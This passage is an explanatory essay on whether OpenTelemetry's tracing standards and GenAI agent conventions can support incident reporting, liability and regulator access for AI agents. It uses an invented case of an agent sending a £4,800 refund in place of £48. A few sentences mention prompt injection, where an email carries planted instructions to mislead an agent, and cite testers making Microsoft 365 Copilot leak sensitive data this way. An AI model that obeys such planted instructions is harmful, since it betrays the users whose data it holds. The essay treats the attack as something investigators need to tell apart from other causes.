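# Open observability standards as a basis for regulating deployed AI agents

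## What an agent trace is, and what regulators might use it for

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools such as browsers, databases or payment services. For example, an agent can issue a refund rather than just answer a question about one. Companies that run agents collect telemetry, which is data that software emits about its own operation as it runs. They use it mainly as they would for any software, to find out what broke, ran slowly or cost too much. But an agent can take different steps in response to the same request on different days. OpenTelemetry's 2025 blog post *AI Agent Observability* notes that developers therefore also feed the telemetry into tools that score how well the agent did its work.

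Much of this data now comes in shared formats. The main one is from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides tools to generate, collect and export telemetry and deliberately leaves storage and display to other tools. Engineers designed the format to help find faults. But a customer who has lost money because of an agent, or an authority that supervises the company running it, also wants to know what the agent did, and the engineers' records may be the best account available.

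In an invented example, an online shop in Dublin uses an agent to handle refunds. A clerk asks it to refund £48 to a customer in Leeds who has returned a kettle. The agent calls a model to plan the job, reads the customer's email, calls the model again, and hands the payment to a second agent. The second agent calls an outside payment company, and the customer receives £4,800 instead of £48.

### The refund as a trace

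The most familiar kind of telemetry is the log, a list of dated entries that a program writes about its own work. The shop's payment software may write entries for hundreds of customers in a day, all mixed together, while the software that reads email keeps a separate log. To follow one refund through both logs, someone has to match entries by time and order number, with some guessing.

A trace is the linked record of everything that the programs involved did to serve one request. It consists of spans, each of which records one timed step. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, each span carries a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, the identifier of the whole trace, and the identifier of its parent, the step that triggered it. The first span, called the root, can be recognised because it has no parent. Developers can attach further named fields, called attributes, such as the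 customer's number or the model that the agent used. *Traces* notes that a single span looks much like a well-organised log entry. The shared trace identifier and the parent links connect these entries, even when they come from different programs in different data centres.

Here is the trace of the kettle refund. All six spans share one trace identifier, and the span identifiers are shortened to two characters so they are easier to read.

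| Step | Span | Parent | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent handles the request (`invoke_agent`) | a1 | none | 8.2 s | Unset |
| First model call (`chat`) | b2 | a1 | 1.9 s | Unset |
| Refund agent reads the customer's email (`execute_tool`) | c3 | a1 | 0.3 s | Unset |
| Second model call (`chat`) | d4 | a1 | 2.4 s | Unset |
| Refund agent hands over to payment agent (`invoke_agent`) | e5 | a1 | 3.4 s | Unset |
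| Payment agent calls the payment company (`execute_tool`) | f6 | e5 | 0.9 s | Unset |

The labels in brackets are semantic conventions, the agreed names and meanings of spans and attributes. These come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which the project still marks as in development. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* explains that a `chat` span represents one call to a model that returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. For hand-overs between agents, Honeycomb, which sells software for reading telemetry, advises that the calling agent emit the `invoke_agent` span and the called agent emit the spans for its own work. So e5 comes from the refund agent and f6 from the payment agent.

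A span's status can be Unset, Error or Ok. OpenTelemetry defines Unset, the default, as an operation that finished without an error, so it doesn't mean that data is missing. Ok is reserved for steps that a developer has expressly marked as successful, while Error would apply if, for example, a server failed to handle the request at all. Every step in the table therefore counts as a success in the engineer's sense, including the payment, because the payment company's server received a valid instruction to send £4,800 and carried it out.

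Neither £48 nor £4,800 appears in the table because the shop had not turned on content capture, an optional feature of the conventions that records the text of prompts, replies and tool calls. Without that text, the six rows are consistent with several explanations. One program may have sent the amount in pence (£48.00 is 4,800 pence) to another that expected pounds. A model may have misread the email. Or the email may have contained an instruction planted to mislead the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a real attack of that kind, in which security testers used an email to make Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent give up sensitive user information.

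### How spans join up, and where the chain breaks

A program has to send the trace's identifier to the next program so that both programs' spans join the same trace. Engineers call this context propagation. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains it with two services. Service A calls service B and includes in its request the trace's identifier and the identifier of A's current span. Service B then opens a new span in the same trace and names A's span as the parent. In the refund case, this is how the payment agent's span f6 gets e5 as its parent, though different programs emitted the two spans.

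For requests over the web, the identifiers travel in a header, a line of text sent with the request. *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines the header's format. The header is 55 characters long and has four parts: a version number, 32 characters for the trace, 16 for the parent span, and two for flags. The standard so far defines only one flag, which indicates whether the sender may have recorded its part of the trace. The standard forbids putting personal information in the header, so it carries a random number and nothing about the clerk or the customer.

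When a request arrives without the header, the receiving software creates a new identifier and starts a new trace. A receiver may also discard the identifier it was sent, as the payment company does. Its software records the refund under its own identifier and includes that identifier in its calls to the banks. The shop's trace therefore stops at f6, which records when the shop sent the request, when it received the answer, and that no error occurred. Someone would need another shared key, such as a payment reference, to find the matching record at the payment company.

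This is common. W3C permits services to restart a trace for privacy, but asks them to do so as rarely as possible. OpenTelemetry warns companies that outsiders could send them forged identifiers, and that internal identifiers sent to outsiders might reveal how a company has arranged its systems. Even within Google Cloud, whether trace context is passed on depends on the service.

A trace can also break inside a single company. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of six agents at IBM, five of which record their model and tool calls with software based on OpenTelemetry. Each agent writes its own log, so an engineer has to join the logs to follow a request from one agent to another. The researchers note that passing the trace context between agents would let engineers follow the request directly.

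A step also leaves a span only if somebody has written code to emit one, which is called instrumentation. The makers of an agent framework can build it in, as OpenTelemetry reports CrewAI does, or a company can add it from a separate library. The hand-over e5 lasted 3.4 seconds, of which the call to the payment company took 0.9. During most of the other 2.5 seconds, the payment agent was making its own model call, which nobody had instrumented. A reader of the table might suspect a missing step from the unexplained time, but could not know there was one.

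### Which traces a company keeps

Traces cost money to process and store, and many look alike, so companies often keep only a share of them, a practice called sampling. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* says that in high-volume systems, a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest of the traffic very accurately. Such a sample is surely good enough to show how long refunds usually take. But if someone needs the record of one particular refund, a shop that keeps a random 1% of its traces has only a one in a hundred chance of still having it.

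This kind of random choice, made at the start of a request, is called head sampling. Tail sampling applies a rule after most or all of the spans have arrived. A common rule is to keep every trace that contains an error, which would miss the kettle refund because its trace contains none. The shop could instead keep every trace with a refund above £1,000, but only if it had set that rule beforehand and recorded the amount as an attribute.

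Each company chooses whether to sample its traces. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling*, a vendor's guide, says that the software keeps every trace by default, but suggests that most applications start by keeping a fixed percentage, such as 10%. OpenTelemetry itself lists regulation that prohibits dropping data as one reason to avoid sampling. Suppose the Dublin shop kept the default setting, so it still has the trace of the refund.

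### Provider and deployer

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, and the two roles that matter most are provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service "under its own name or trademark", for payment or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. An annotated text of *Article 3* that marks the Act's 2026 amendments shows both definitions unchanged.

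If the shop bought its refund agent from a software company that sells it under its own brand, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. If the agent runs on another firm's general-purpose model, the software company is also a "downstream provider" under the Act, and the firm that put the model on the market is a provider too. A payment agent from a different supplier would add another provider. If the shop had built the refund agent itself and put it to work under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service under the Act includes a company's own use. The clerk acts for the shop. The payment company is neither provider nor deployer of the refund agent, although it holds half of the evidence.

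### Three public uses

The first possible use is incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority what happened. The Act's term is "serious incident", and the European Commission's text limits it to an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
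- serious harm to property or the environment

A £4,800 refund for a kettle would hardly qualify, though an agent that altered a prescription might produce a similar trace. Ezell and colleagues define an incident more broadly, as any event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm, which would include the refund. They group the possible causes into how developers built the agent, the circumstances it met (such as a malicious email), and errors in how it handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request. They argue that investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools to tell these causes apart. A record used for incident reporting would therefore have to include what the agent received, what it did at each step and when, and what harm followed, in enough detail for someone to work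 out the cause.

The second use is liability, which in this case means settling who must answer for the £4,800. Liability depends on delegation, the authority that a person or service gives an agent to act and that the agent may pass on to other agents. The clerk had authority to order a refund of £48, the refund agent acted on that order, and the payment agent acted on whatever the refund agent passed to it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a log records the second agent's call to an outside service but not that the first agent started the task. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, would have every entry in a trace name who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, what tool it used, whose authority it acted under and which constraints applied. According to *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI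 Systems* (2026), accountability attaches to delegated authority, whereas traces and spans follow program execution. To establish liability, the record would have to link each action, through every hand-over, to the person or company under whose authority the agent took it.

The third use, regulator access, lets an authority inspect the records itself instead of relying on the company's account of them. National bodies that the Act calls market surveillance authorities would do much of this work. They would need the record to be kept until they ask for it, to cover the events in question, and to arrive in a form that their staff can read and check for later changes. In the kettle case they would have to make two requests, because the shop holds one trace and the payment company holds another under a different number.

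## How tracing standards are made and why companies adopt them

The trace of the kettle refund follows a design that Benjamin Sigelman and colleagues at Google published in 2010. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* describes how Google followed a single request, such as a web search, through the many machines that helped answer it. Dapper already had spans, parent links and shared trace identifiers. Google built the instrumentation into a few libraries that nearly all of its programs used, so most of its developers got traces without writing tracing code. The first production version sampled about one trace in 1,024.

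### Two rival projects and a merger

Google did not release Dapper, but the paper gave enough detail for others to copy the design. Twitter's engineers built Zipkin from it and released the code in 2012, and monitoring software vendors built their own, incompatible tools. According to a 2026 OpenTelemetry post, every vendor had its own format and instrumentation libraries. A customer who wanted to change vendors had to replace the libraries in its code.

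OpenTracing and OpenCensus were attempts to fix this. OpenTracing belonged to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation that hosts open-source projects for cloud computing. It standardised only the interface, meaning the commands a program uses to report a span, and left vendors to write the software that carries them out. OpenCensus, which came from Google, also supplied working software, and it collected both traces and metrics (running measurements such as requests per second).

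A tracing standard loses much of its value when a second one competes with it. The maintainer of a popular database library had to choose one project or maintain instrumentation for both. If the maintainer chose one, companies that used the other had gaps in their traces wherever that library ran. Chris Aniszczyk, CNCF's chief technology officer, told the outlet TFiR that members and users had complained that this was no use to them and wanted a single project. The developers merged the two as OpenTelemetry in May 2019. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) likewise gives the community's split as the reason for the merger.

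OpenTracing's developers gave up on a standard that was only an interface, because OpenTelemetry comes with working software. OpenCensus's developers gave up a package that tightly joined the interface to the software behind it. OpenTelemetry keeps the two separate, so a company can replace the software without changing its instrumentation. Both groups also gave up their projects' names, and the maintainers archived OpenTracing in January 2022 and OpenCensus in July 2023. Companies that had built on either one had to convert to OpenTelemetry.

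The 55-character header that carries a trace's identifier from one program to the next comes from W3C, a formal standards body. Zipkin's headers had names beginning with "X-B3" and other tools used other names, so a trace could break wherever a request passed from one vendor's tool to another's. A W3C working group agreed on a single header, and W3C first published *Trace Context* as a finished standard in February 2020. W3C's member organisations review each specification, the working group has to show that independent programs can implement it, and participants agree to license any patents it depends on free of charge. Some companies work on both W3C and OpenTelemetry standards. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports contributing to *Trace Context* and OpenTelemetry. W3C's slow procedure suits a four-part header that rarely needs to change. OpenTelemetry itself sets the names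 for what an agent does, which have changed with almost every release.

### How a field gets into the conventions

Anyone can propose a change. Suppose an engineer at the Dublin shop wants a new attribute that names the person who authorised a refund. She first signs a licence agreement covering her contribution, then opens a pull request, which is a proposed edit to the project's files that anyone can read and comment on. According to OpenTelemetry's *Contributing*, she should link to the instrumentation that the change affects, and if the change is non-trivial, someone should prototype it in that instrumentation.

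OpenTelemetry's *How to write semantic conventions* tells authors to reuse existing attributes where they can. A new attribute should clearly benefit end users, and its author should have a plan for where the conventions will use it and how instrumentation will fill it in. The maintainers may still reject it. "End users" in OpenTelemetry's writing generally means the organisations that run its software, so the engineer would do better to argue that the name helps shops track down wrong refunds than that a court might want it one day.

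Approvers review the pull request, and the working group's maintainers decide whether to accept it. OpenTelemetry currently lists two maintainers and five approvers for its generative AI conventions, which cover both model calls and agents. The working group discusses agents in a video call every Monday. Anyone can join these calls, and OpenTelemetry records them.

OpenTelemetry's working groups largely run themselves. According to the project's explanation of its governance, each group's maintainers make the final decision on technical questions. Above them, a Technical Committee is responsible for technical development as a whole, and an elected Governance Committee, which had nine members before the latest election, governs the project. OpenTelemetry's *Announcing the 2026 Governance Committee Election Results* (2026) reports that 345 of 836 eligible contributors voted, or 41%. A year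 earlier, 273 of 702 voted, and the five winners took two-year terms, according to OpenTelemetry's *Announcing the 2025 Governance Committee Election Results* (2025).

### Who the decision-makers work for

Many of the people in these roles work for companies that sell telemetry software or cloud computing. An early 2025 version of OpenTelemetry's *Areas of Interest* lists Technical Committee members from Dynatrace, Splunk, Lightstep, New Relic, Google and Microsoft. The Microsoft employee was Liudmila Molkova, who is also one of the two maintainers of the generative AI conventions. At about the same time, OpenTelemetry's senior reviewers, called specification sponsors, included people from Honeycomb, Grafana Labs, Cisco and Oracle.

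People often change employers but stay in the project. Ted Young, a co-creator of OpenTelemetry, appears under Lightstep in that list of sponsors and under Grafana Labs in CNCF's announcement of May 2026. Juraci Paixão Kröhling moved from Grafana Labs to run a company called OllyGarden and still sits on the Governance Committee.

OpenTelemetry limits how much influence one company can have. Its *Governance Charter* bars a candidate if two people from the candidate's company already hold seats that are not up for election, and it requires every candidate to have endorsements from contributors at three different companies. Its *Tech Committee Charter* allows at most a quarter of the Technical Committee to come from one employer. These rules make it hard for a single vendor to shape the format to suit its own product. They offer no protection when the vendors all want the same thing, such as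 instrumentation that is cheap to maintain.

CNCF counts over 12,000 contributors to OpenTelemetry from over 2,800 companies since 2019. OpenTelemetry's post gives the figure as 12,000 "contributions", which must be a mistake, since Dynatrace alone claims more than 46,000 contributions. The active core is much smaller. Morgan McLean, another co-creator, says over 2,000 people contribute in a quarter, and fewer than half that number were eligible to vote in October.

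The outside groups that OpenTelemetry lists as related to its work are all technical, and none is a regulator or consumer body. The best known is W3C's tracing group. The membership lists give account names without employers, so an official could be contributing unnoticed. A market surveillance authority could also openly send an engineer to the Monday call. She could propose a field on the same terms as a company's engineer, though she would need somebody to write the prototype.

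### What graduation and the maturity labels promise

CNCF hosts OpenTelemetry, sets its licensing policy and judges how mature it is, but does not decide which attributes a span should have. According to Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability* (2026), CNCF accepted the project in 2019 and moved it to incubation, the middle maturity level, in 2021. On 21 May 2026, CNCF announced that the project had reached graduation, the highest level.

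To graduate, a project must show that many organisations run it in production and that it has regular contributors from several companies, written governance rules and stable interfaces. It also needs an independent security audit, with all critical findings fixed. CNCF's Technical Oversight Committee, a panel of experts from across the industry, then reviews the application. Graduation is good evidence that OpenTelemetry will still exist in five years, but much weaker evidence about any one part of the project, because OpenTelemetry gives each part its own maturity label.

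The labels indicate how much a part may still change, and run from development through alpha, beta and release candidate to stable. In August 2026 OpenTelemetry (2026) moved its logging software for the Go programming language from beta to release candidate. The developers considered the design ready, but wanted people to test it in real applications before making any guarantees. In October OpenTelemetry (2026) declared its language for filtering and editing telemetry stable, and promised that instructions written for version 1.0 would keep working in every later 1.x version.

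A separate policy covers the software that companies build into their own programs, such as instrumentation libraries. Since October, OpenTelemetry (2026) has let the stable parts of that software change their behaviour in a minor update if a security fix requires it and the release notes explain the effect. The public interfaces must remain compatible.

An authority might write a program that searches traces for refunds. If the conventions behind those traces were stable, the program would still work after the next update. While they are in development, any update could break it, so somebody has to check the program against each new version. A stable label also doesn't mean the fields are the right ones, since engineers can make a poor set of names as stable as a good one.

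### The agent conventions and their changing names

Before OpenTelemetry had any conventions for AI, other developers invented their own. Zach Groves, an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, dates this to 2023 and early 2024 in his conference talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026). He names OpenLLMetry, OpenInference and Langtrace, which each used different field names for the same model calls.

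OpenTelemetry formed its generative AI working group in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an article by Greptime, which sells a telemetry database. At first the group wanted only to standardise how to record which model was called, how long the call took, and how much text went in and out. Groves notes that versions 1.27 and 1.28, from 2024, had nothing on tools or agents. OpenTelemetry labelled version 1.27 of its *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* "Experimental" and encouraged people to try the conventions in "limited non-critical workloads". It then wrote its first draft for agents, based on a white paper by Google.

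Version 1.37, in mid-2025, changed names that people were already using. The attribute for the company supplying the model, for instance, changed from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Earlier versions also recorded each message in a conversation as a separate event, which produced many small entries that were hard to search. Version 1.37 gathered the messages into three attributes. Greptime's list shows changes to the generative AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.41, for example, requires the name of a tool span to include the tool, so the step in the refund trace where the agent reads the email would need a name such as `execute_tool read_email`.

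Renaming a field is awkward when thousands of companies have dashboards that depend on the old name, so OpenTelemetry avoided changing the defaults for existing users. The later text of its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells the makers of instrumentation that follows version 1.36 or earlier not to change what it emits by default. Developers have to turn on a setting to get the newer fields. Groves says there are now almost two sets of conventions. Even OpenTelemetry's own Python library, which he ranks among the best, emits fields derived from version 1.28 unless someone changes the setting.

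In the refund case, the shop's agent might record its model supplier under the old name and the payment agent under the new one, and both would be following OpenTelemetry's instructions. Someone who searched the trace for all calls to that supplier using only the new name would find the payment agent's calls but miss the shop's, and would see no error. Groves warns of the same problem in dashboards, where a mismatched name shows up as a zero.

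### Are the agent conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions were not stable when Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, checked them in August, although some pages describe them as stable since June 2026. According to Wang, OpenTelemetry moved the conventions into their own repository in June so that the group working on them could revise them on its own schedule. The new repository already existed on 22 May, with 123 open issues. *Moved*, the notice OpenTelemetry left at the old address, announces the new location but no change of status.

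The conventions could hardly have become stable in June, because there was no release to carry the guarantee. That month, the front page of OpenTelemetry's repository for them showed "No releases published". The space for the schema address, which lets software recognise the version that a record follows, still held "TODO". Wang found the conventions marked as in development, with no official release, as of 21 August.

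The project graduated in May and the conventions moved in June, and a hurried reader could mistake either event for a sign that the conventions had become stable. Vendors' guides add to the confusion. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, rates the basic model-call fields "Stable / Release Candidate" and considers them safe for permanent dashboards. It may be right about which names will survive, and Greptime also thinks the core concepts have settled. But OpenTelemetry had not promised to keep the names stable, and in May Greptime found no public date for such a commitment.

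### Why companies use an unfinished standard

Fear of being tied to one vendor has driven adoption from the start. In 2025, OpenTelemetry gave this concern as the reason for agent conventions, noting that many companies made tools for monitoring and evaluating agents. A business that instruments its agents once in a shared format can later send the data to another vendor without rewriting anything. Greptime cites a 2026 report by Elastic, itself a vendor, in which 89% of companies running OpenTelemetry in production rated a vendor's compliance with it as "critical" or "very important".

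Tracing standards also benefit vendors. Michele Mancioppi, an OpenTelemetry maintainer who works for the vendor Dash0, says in CNCF's announcement that vendors used to compete on who had the best telemetry, and now compete on what they do with telemetry that everyone has. The change especially helps small vendors, which no longer have to write instrumentation for every programming language before they can win a customer.

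The shared format also saves work. Datadog and Grafana have built dashboards that use OpenTelemetry's field names, so a company that uses those names gets charts of cost and delay without designing them. Groves adds that agent traces can go through the systems a company already has for its other software, with the same rules for sampling and for removing sensitive text. This is convenient for engineers, but rules written for ordinary web traffic may remove agent traces, or text within them, that someone later needs for a complete record.

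CNCF reports 1.36 billion downloads of OpenTelemetry's JavaScript interface package in twelve months, and more than 1.3 billion of the Python one. These figures are a poor measure of how many companies use OpenTelemetry, because automated systems download the same package every time they rebuild a program. They also cover every kind of software, so they do not show how many companies trace agents.

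Support from companies that make models and agent platforms is better evidence. On 14 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a public beta that sends traces from its developer platform to any tool that accepts OpenTelemetry's format. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) names twelve such tools and states that the traces follow the generative AI conventions. Daws's *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (2026) reports that Anthropic added another tool, Databricks MLflow, in November. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a similar export for the agents that Salesforce's customers run. Groves lists agent frameworks from Microsoft and Amazon that now emit traces in OpenTelemetry's format without an add-on.

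When the platform emits the trace, the record depends less on how careful each customer's developers were. If the payment agent in the refund case had run on a platform with such an export, and its owner had switched it on, the trace would have included a span for the missing model call. Anthropic also advises customers to review an agent's traces and widen its access as it proves reliable, so the traces help justify giving the agent more authority as well as helping to find faults.

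### Rival conventions

OpenTelemetry has not yet absorbed all its rivals. OpenLLMetry, from the company Traceloop, has come closest to adopting its conventions. It began replacing its own `llm.` names with OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.` names in early 2026, but by May it had converted only some of its libraries and still emitted the old names alongside the new ones. OpenInference, from the company Arize, keeps its own names by default. Groves found that OpenInference's adapter takes traces that already follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and rewrites them into its own, so the standard names are lost before the data is stored. Langfuse's adapter does the same with traces in the older OpenTelemetry format.

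His ranking is personal, and Datadog competes with some of the companies in it. But anyone can check his findings against the data the software emits, and he also criticises tools whose makers sell no rival product. Spring AI, for instance, uses the right names but sends every number as text, so the receiving software has to convert it before adding anything up. OpenTelemetry has also adopted features from frameworks, and version 1.38 includes fields for scoring an agent's work that came from Pydantic AI.

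Many companies use none of these libraries and write their own instrumentation. Groves found that its quality ranges from perfect to "wildly off", with made-up names for standard fields and attributes named after internal jargon. He advises distrusting claims of compatibility and looking at the raw spans. OpenTelemetry's Weaver can automate part of this by comparing the emitted fields with the conventions.

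OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that instrumenting each new framework takes substantial engineering time, because someone has to find where to attach the instrumentation, match the framework's operations to the conventions, and keep up as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry is now testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work. The agents propose a plan, write the code and check its output with Weaver, and engineers review both the plan and the resulting pull request.

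## What the OpenTelemetry conventions record about an agent

OpenTelemetry's conventions define a few types of span for agents, list the attributes that belong on each, and give every attribute a requirement level. Instrumentation must always fill in a *required* attribute, and must fill in a *conditionally required* one when a stated condition holds, such as the step ending in an error. It should fill in a *recommended* attribute by default if the value is readily available, and it fills in an *opt-in* attribute only if someone switches it on. The conventions are not yet stable, so some of the names may still change. OpenTelemetry also cannot make any company follow them.

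### Agents and workflows

A `create_agent` span records that a program has set up an agent, usually on a remote service. OpenTelemetry requires the span to include the names of the operation and the model's supplier. The agent's name, identifier, description and version number should also appear if the application provides them. The developers' instructions to the agent are recorded only if someone opts in. The Dublin shop set up its refund agent long before the kettle came back, so the agent's `create_agent` span is in a much older trace, not in the refund trace.

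An `invoke_agent` span records a call to an agent that already exists. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.41 split this span in two. A program emits a client span when it calls an agent on a remote service, such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and an internal span when the agent runs inside the same program, as with the LangChain and CrewAI frameworks. Both spans must record the operation and the model's supplier and, where available, the agent's name and version and identifiers for the conversation and any data source the agent used. Only the client span has a field for the server's address, which OpenTelemetry recommends including. If the payment agent in the refund case runs on another company's machines, the hand-over e5 is a client span, and the address helps show where the request went.

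The version number is useful after a fault because the shop may have changed its agent since then. But if the developers edit the agent's instructions without changing the number, two agents that behave differently will look the same in the traces.

Version 1.41 also added `invoke_workflow`, a span for a process that combines several agents. It requires only the operation's name, and includes the workflow's name where available. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of instrumentation to emit the span only if they can reliably distinguish a workflow from an agent. CrewAI has a separate concept for a group of agents, so its traces should contain the span. ADK uses agents to direct other agents and reports them all as `invoke_agent`. The same refund could produce differently structured traces in the two frameworks, and both would follow the conventions. An authority that wanted to count the agents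 involved in a decision would have to allow for this difference.

### Model calls and tool calls

The span for a model call, `chat` in the refund trace, has the most attributes. OpenTelemetry requires the operation and the model's supplier, and also the name of the requested model if it is available. It recommends recording:

- the model that actually answered
- how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) went in and came out
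- why the model stopped writing
- settings such as temperature, which affects how much the replies vary

The model a program requests can differ from the one that produces the response. In OpenTelemetry's example values, a program requests `gpt-4` and the response comes from `gpt-4-0613`, a specific dated version. Someone who wants to repeat the call needs the name of that dated version.

A required attribute can also be wrong. Several platforms accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can use OpenAI's software library to reach another company's model. The instrumentation may then record `openai` as the supplier. OpenTelemetry acknowledges that the value is based on the information available to the instrumentation, and suggests that the model names and the server's address may help identify the real system.

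An `execute_tool` span records the use of a tool. It must include the operation's name, and an error type if the call failed. The conventions recommend also recording the tool's name, description and type, and an identifier for the call. The type indicates roughly where the work happened. An "extension" calls an outside service from the agent's side, a "function" is run by the application, and a "datastore" looks up data. Recording the tool's arguments and result is opt-in. In many companies the application's own code runs the tools, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add these spans by hand where automatic instrumentation does not cover them.

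The conventions also define a `retrieval` span for searches of a document collection. It includes the collection's identifier by default, but the search text and the list of documents found are opt-in. In August, Wang found further operations for planning and agent memory in the conventions' new repository.

### Tools reached through the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The agent's program is the client, the program that offers the tool is the server, and each can emit its own span. Both spans must record the method and should record the protocol version. When the client calls a tool, the method is `tools/call` and the spans must also name the tool. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* also lists an attribute for the address of a resource, such as a particular part of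 a customer database.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) message may travel between two programs on the same computer, with no web request to carry the usual 55-character header. The client can instead put the same string in a part of the message called `_meta`. The MCP project has documented the names to use there, chosen to match existing software. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), the documentation for a Go instrumentation package, describes using this method to join the client's and server's spans in one trace. The server still has to read the string and emit its own span.

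MCP also creates a risk of double counting, because the agent framework may already have emitted an `execute_tool` span for a call before the MCP software emits its own. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the MCP software should then add its attributes to the existing span instead of creating a second one. If it does not, one refund may appear in the trace as two tool calls.

### Events and metrics

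An event, like a log entry, is a dated record, and it has an agreed name and fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event that describes a model call in detail, including the chat history. According to Wang, this event is opt-in and can hold the text separately from the trace. The OpenTelemetry document also notes that events are not yet available in some programming languages.

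Another event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, records an evaluation of an agent's work, with a score, a label and an explanation. OpenTelemetry recommends recording this event but does not do the evaluation. The shop could run a program that compares each refund with the price of the order and labels the kettle refund as wrong. Without such a program, the trace contains no sign that £4,800 was the wrong amount.

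OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* covers measurements such as the number of tokens, how long each operation took, and how long the first part of a reply took to arrive. An early version recommended recording the token count wherever it was readily available. Programs normally calculate metrics from all their calls, including those whose traces they later discard, so the totals stay accurate, but nobody can use a total to identify a single transaction such as the kettle refund.

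### Content capture and where the text goes

The conventions have six opt-in fields for the text of model calls and the details of tool use. `gen_ai.system_instructions` holds the developer's instructions, `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the prompt and earlier conversation, and `gen_ai.output.messages` holds the reply. `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result` hold a tool's input and output, and `gen_ai.tool.definitions` describes the tools available to the agent.

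OpenTelemetry gives size and sensitivity as the reasons. Long conversations cost money to store and may exceed the limits of the software that receives them. They also often contain personal information, which is subject to privacy law. Companies may also want to give more people access to operational data than to customers' messages, since an engineer investigating slow refunds, for example, has no need to read a customer's email.

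A company that wants the text can record it on the spans. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where the volume is manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the storage complies with them, as in testing before launch. For live systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends keeping the text in separate storage and putting only a reference on the span. The company can then give engineers access to the traces and limit the text to a smaller group.

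A developer can supply a hook, a piece of code that receives the instructions, prompts and replies as the agent runs and uploads them. OpenTelemetry advises calling the hook even for traces that sampling will discard, so a company that keeps one trace in ten could still hold the text of every model call that its instrumentation covers. The hook also receives the span, so it can store the trace's identifier with the text, which would help someone match the text to the trace later.

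The hook can edit the text as well as copy it, for instance to remove a customer's name. If the company also records the text on the span, OpenTelemetry advises using the edited version. OpenTelemetry has yet to define a format for references to the stored text, so each company can invent its own. An authority with traces from ten companies might have to learn ten ways of finding the matching text and request access to ten stores.

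### The refund with and without content capture

Span f6 records the kettle refund, which the payment company's software carried out. Here is what it contains with the default settings and with content capture on, for an invented tool called `issue_refund`.

| Attribute of f6 | Default settings | Content capture on |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | `execute_tool` |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `issue_refund` | `issue_refund` |
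| `gen_ai.tool.type` | `extension` | `extension` |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Refund a customer's payment | Refund a customer's payment |
| `error.type` | none | none |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | none | amount 4800.00, currency GBP |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | none | refund accepted, 4800.00 GBP |

With the default settings, the span shows that the agent used its refund tool and that the call ended without an error. The refund amount could appear in the call's arguments or result, but OpenTelemetry makes both opt-in, and none of the span's default attributes is meant for the amount. The shop's developers could add their own attribute for it, but software written for the standard names would not be able to interpret it.

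The default record contains a few clues about the cause. The record of the second model call, d4, includes the number of input tokens, which grows with the length of the customer's email. If that number is unusually high, an investigator might suspect that somebody hid instructions in the email, but the customer might just have written a long message about the kettle.

If content capture is on, the investigator can read what happened. Suppose the cause was a mix-up of units. The request on a1 asks for a refund of £48. The result on c3 contains the email, which asks for the money back and has no planted instructions. The reply on d4 gives the amount as `4800` without a unit, though the refund agent meant pence. The hand-over e5 contains the same number, and f6 gives the payment company the amount as £4,800.

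The number's meaning changed between e5 and f6. The payment agent called its model in between, but that call was not instrumented, so it emitted no span and content capture could not record its text. The investigator can see that the units went wrong but cannot tell whether the payment agent's model or its ordinary code was at fault. The missing span would normally also have included the definition of `issue_refund`, which might state that amounts are in pounds.

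This also assumes that both agents had content capture on. If the payment agent's supplier had left it off, the trace would show `4800` leaving the refund agent but not what the payment agent did with it. OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to shorten or filter messages, so even a captured conversation may be missing the part that matters.

### What filters remove

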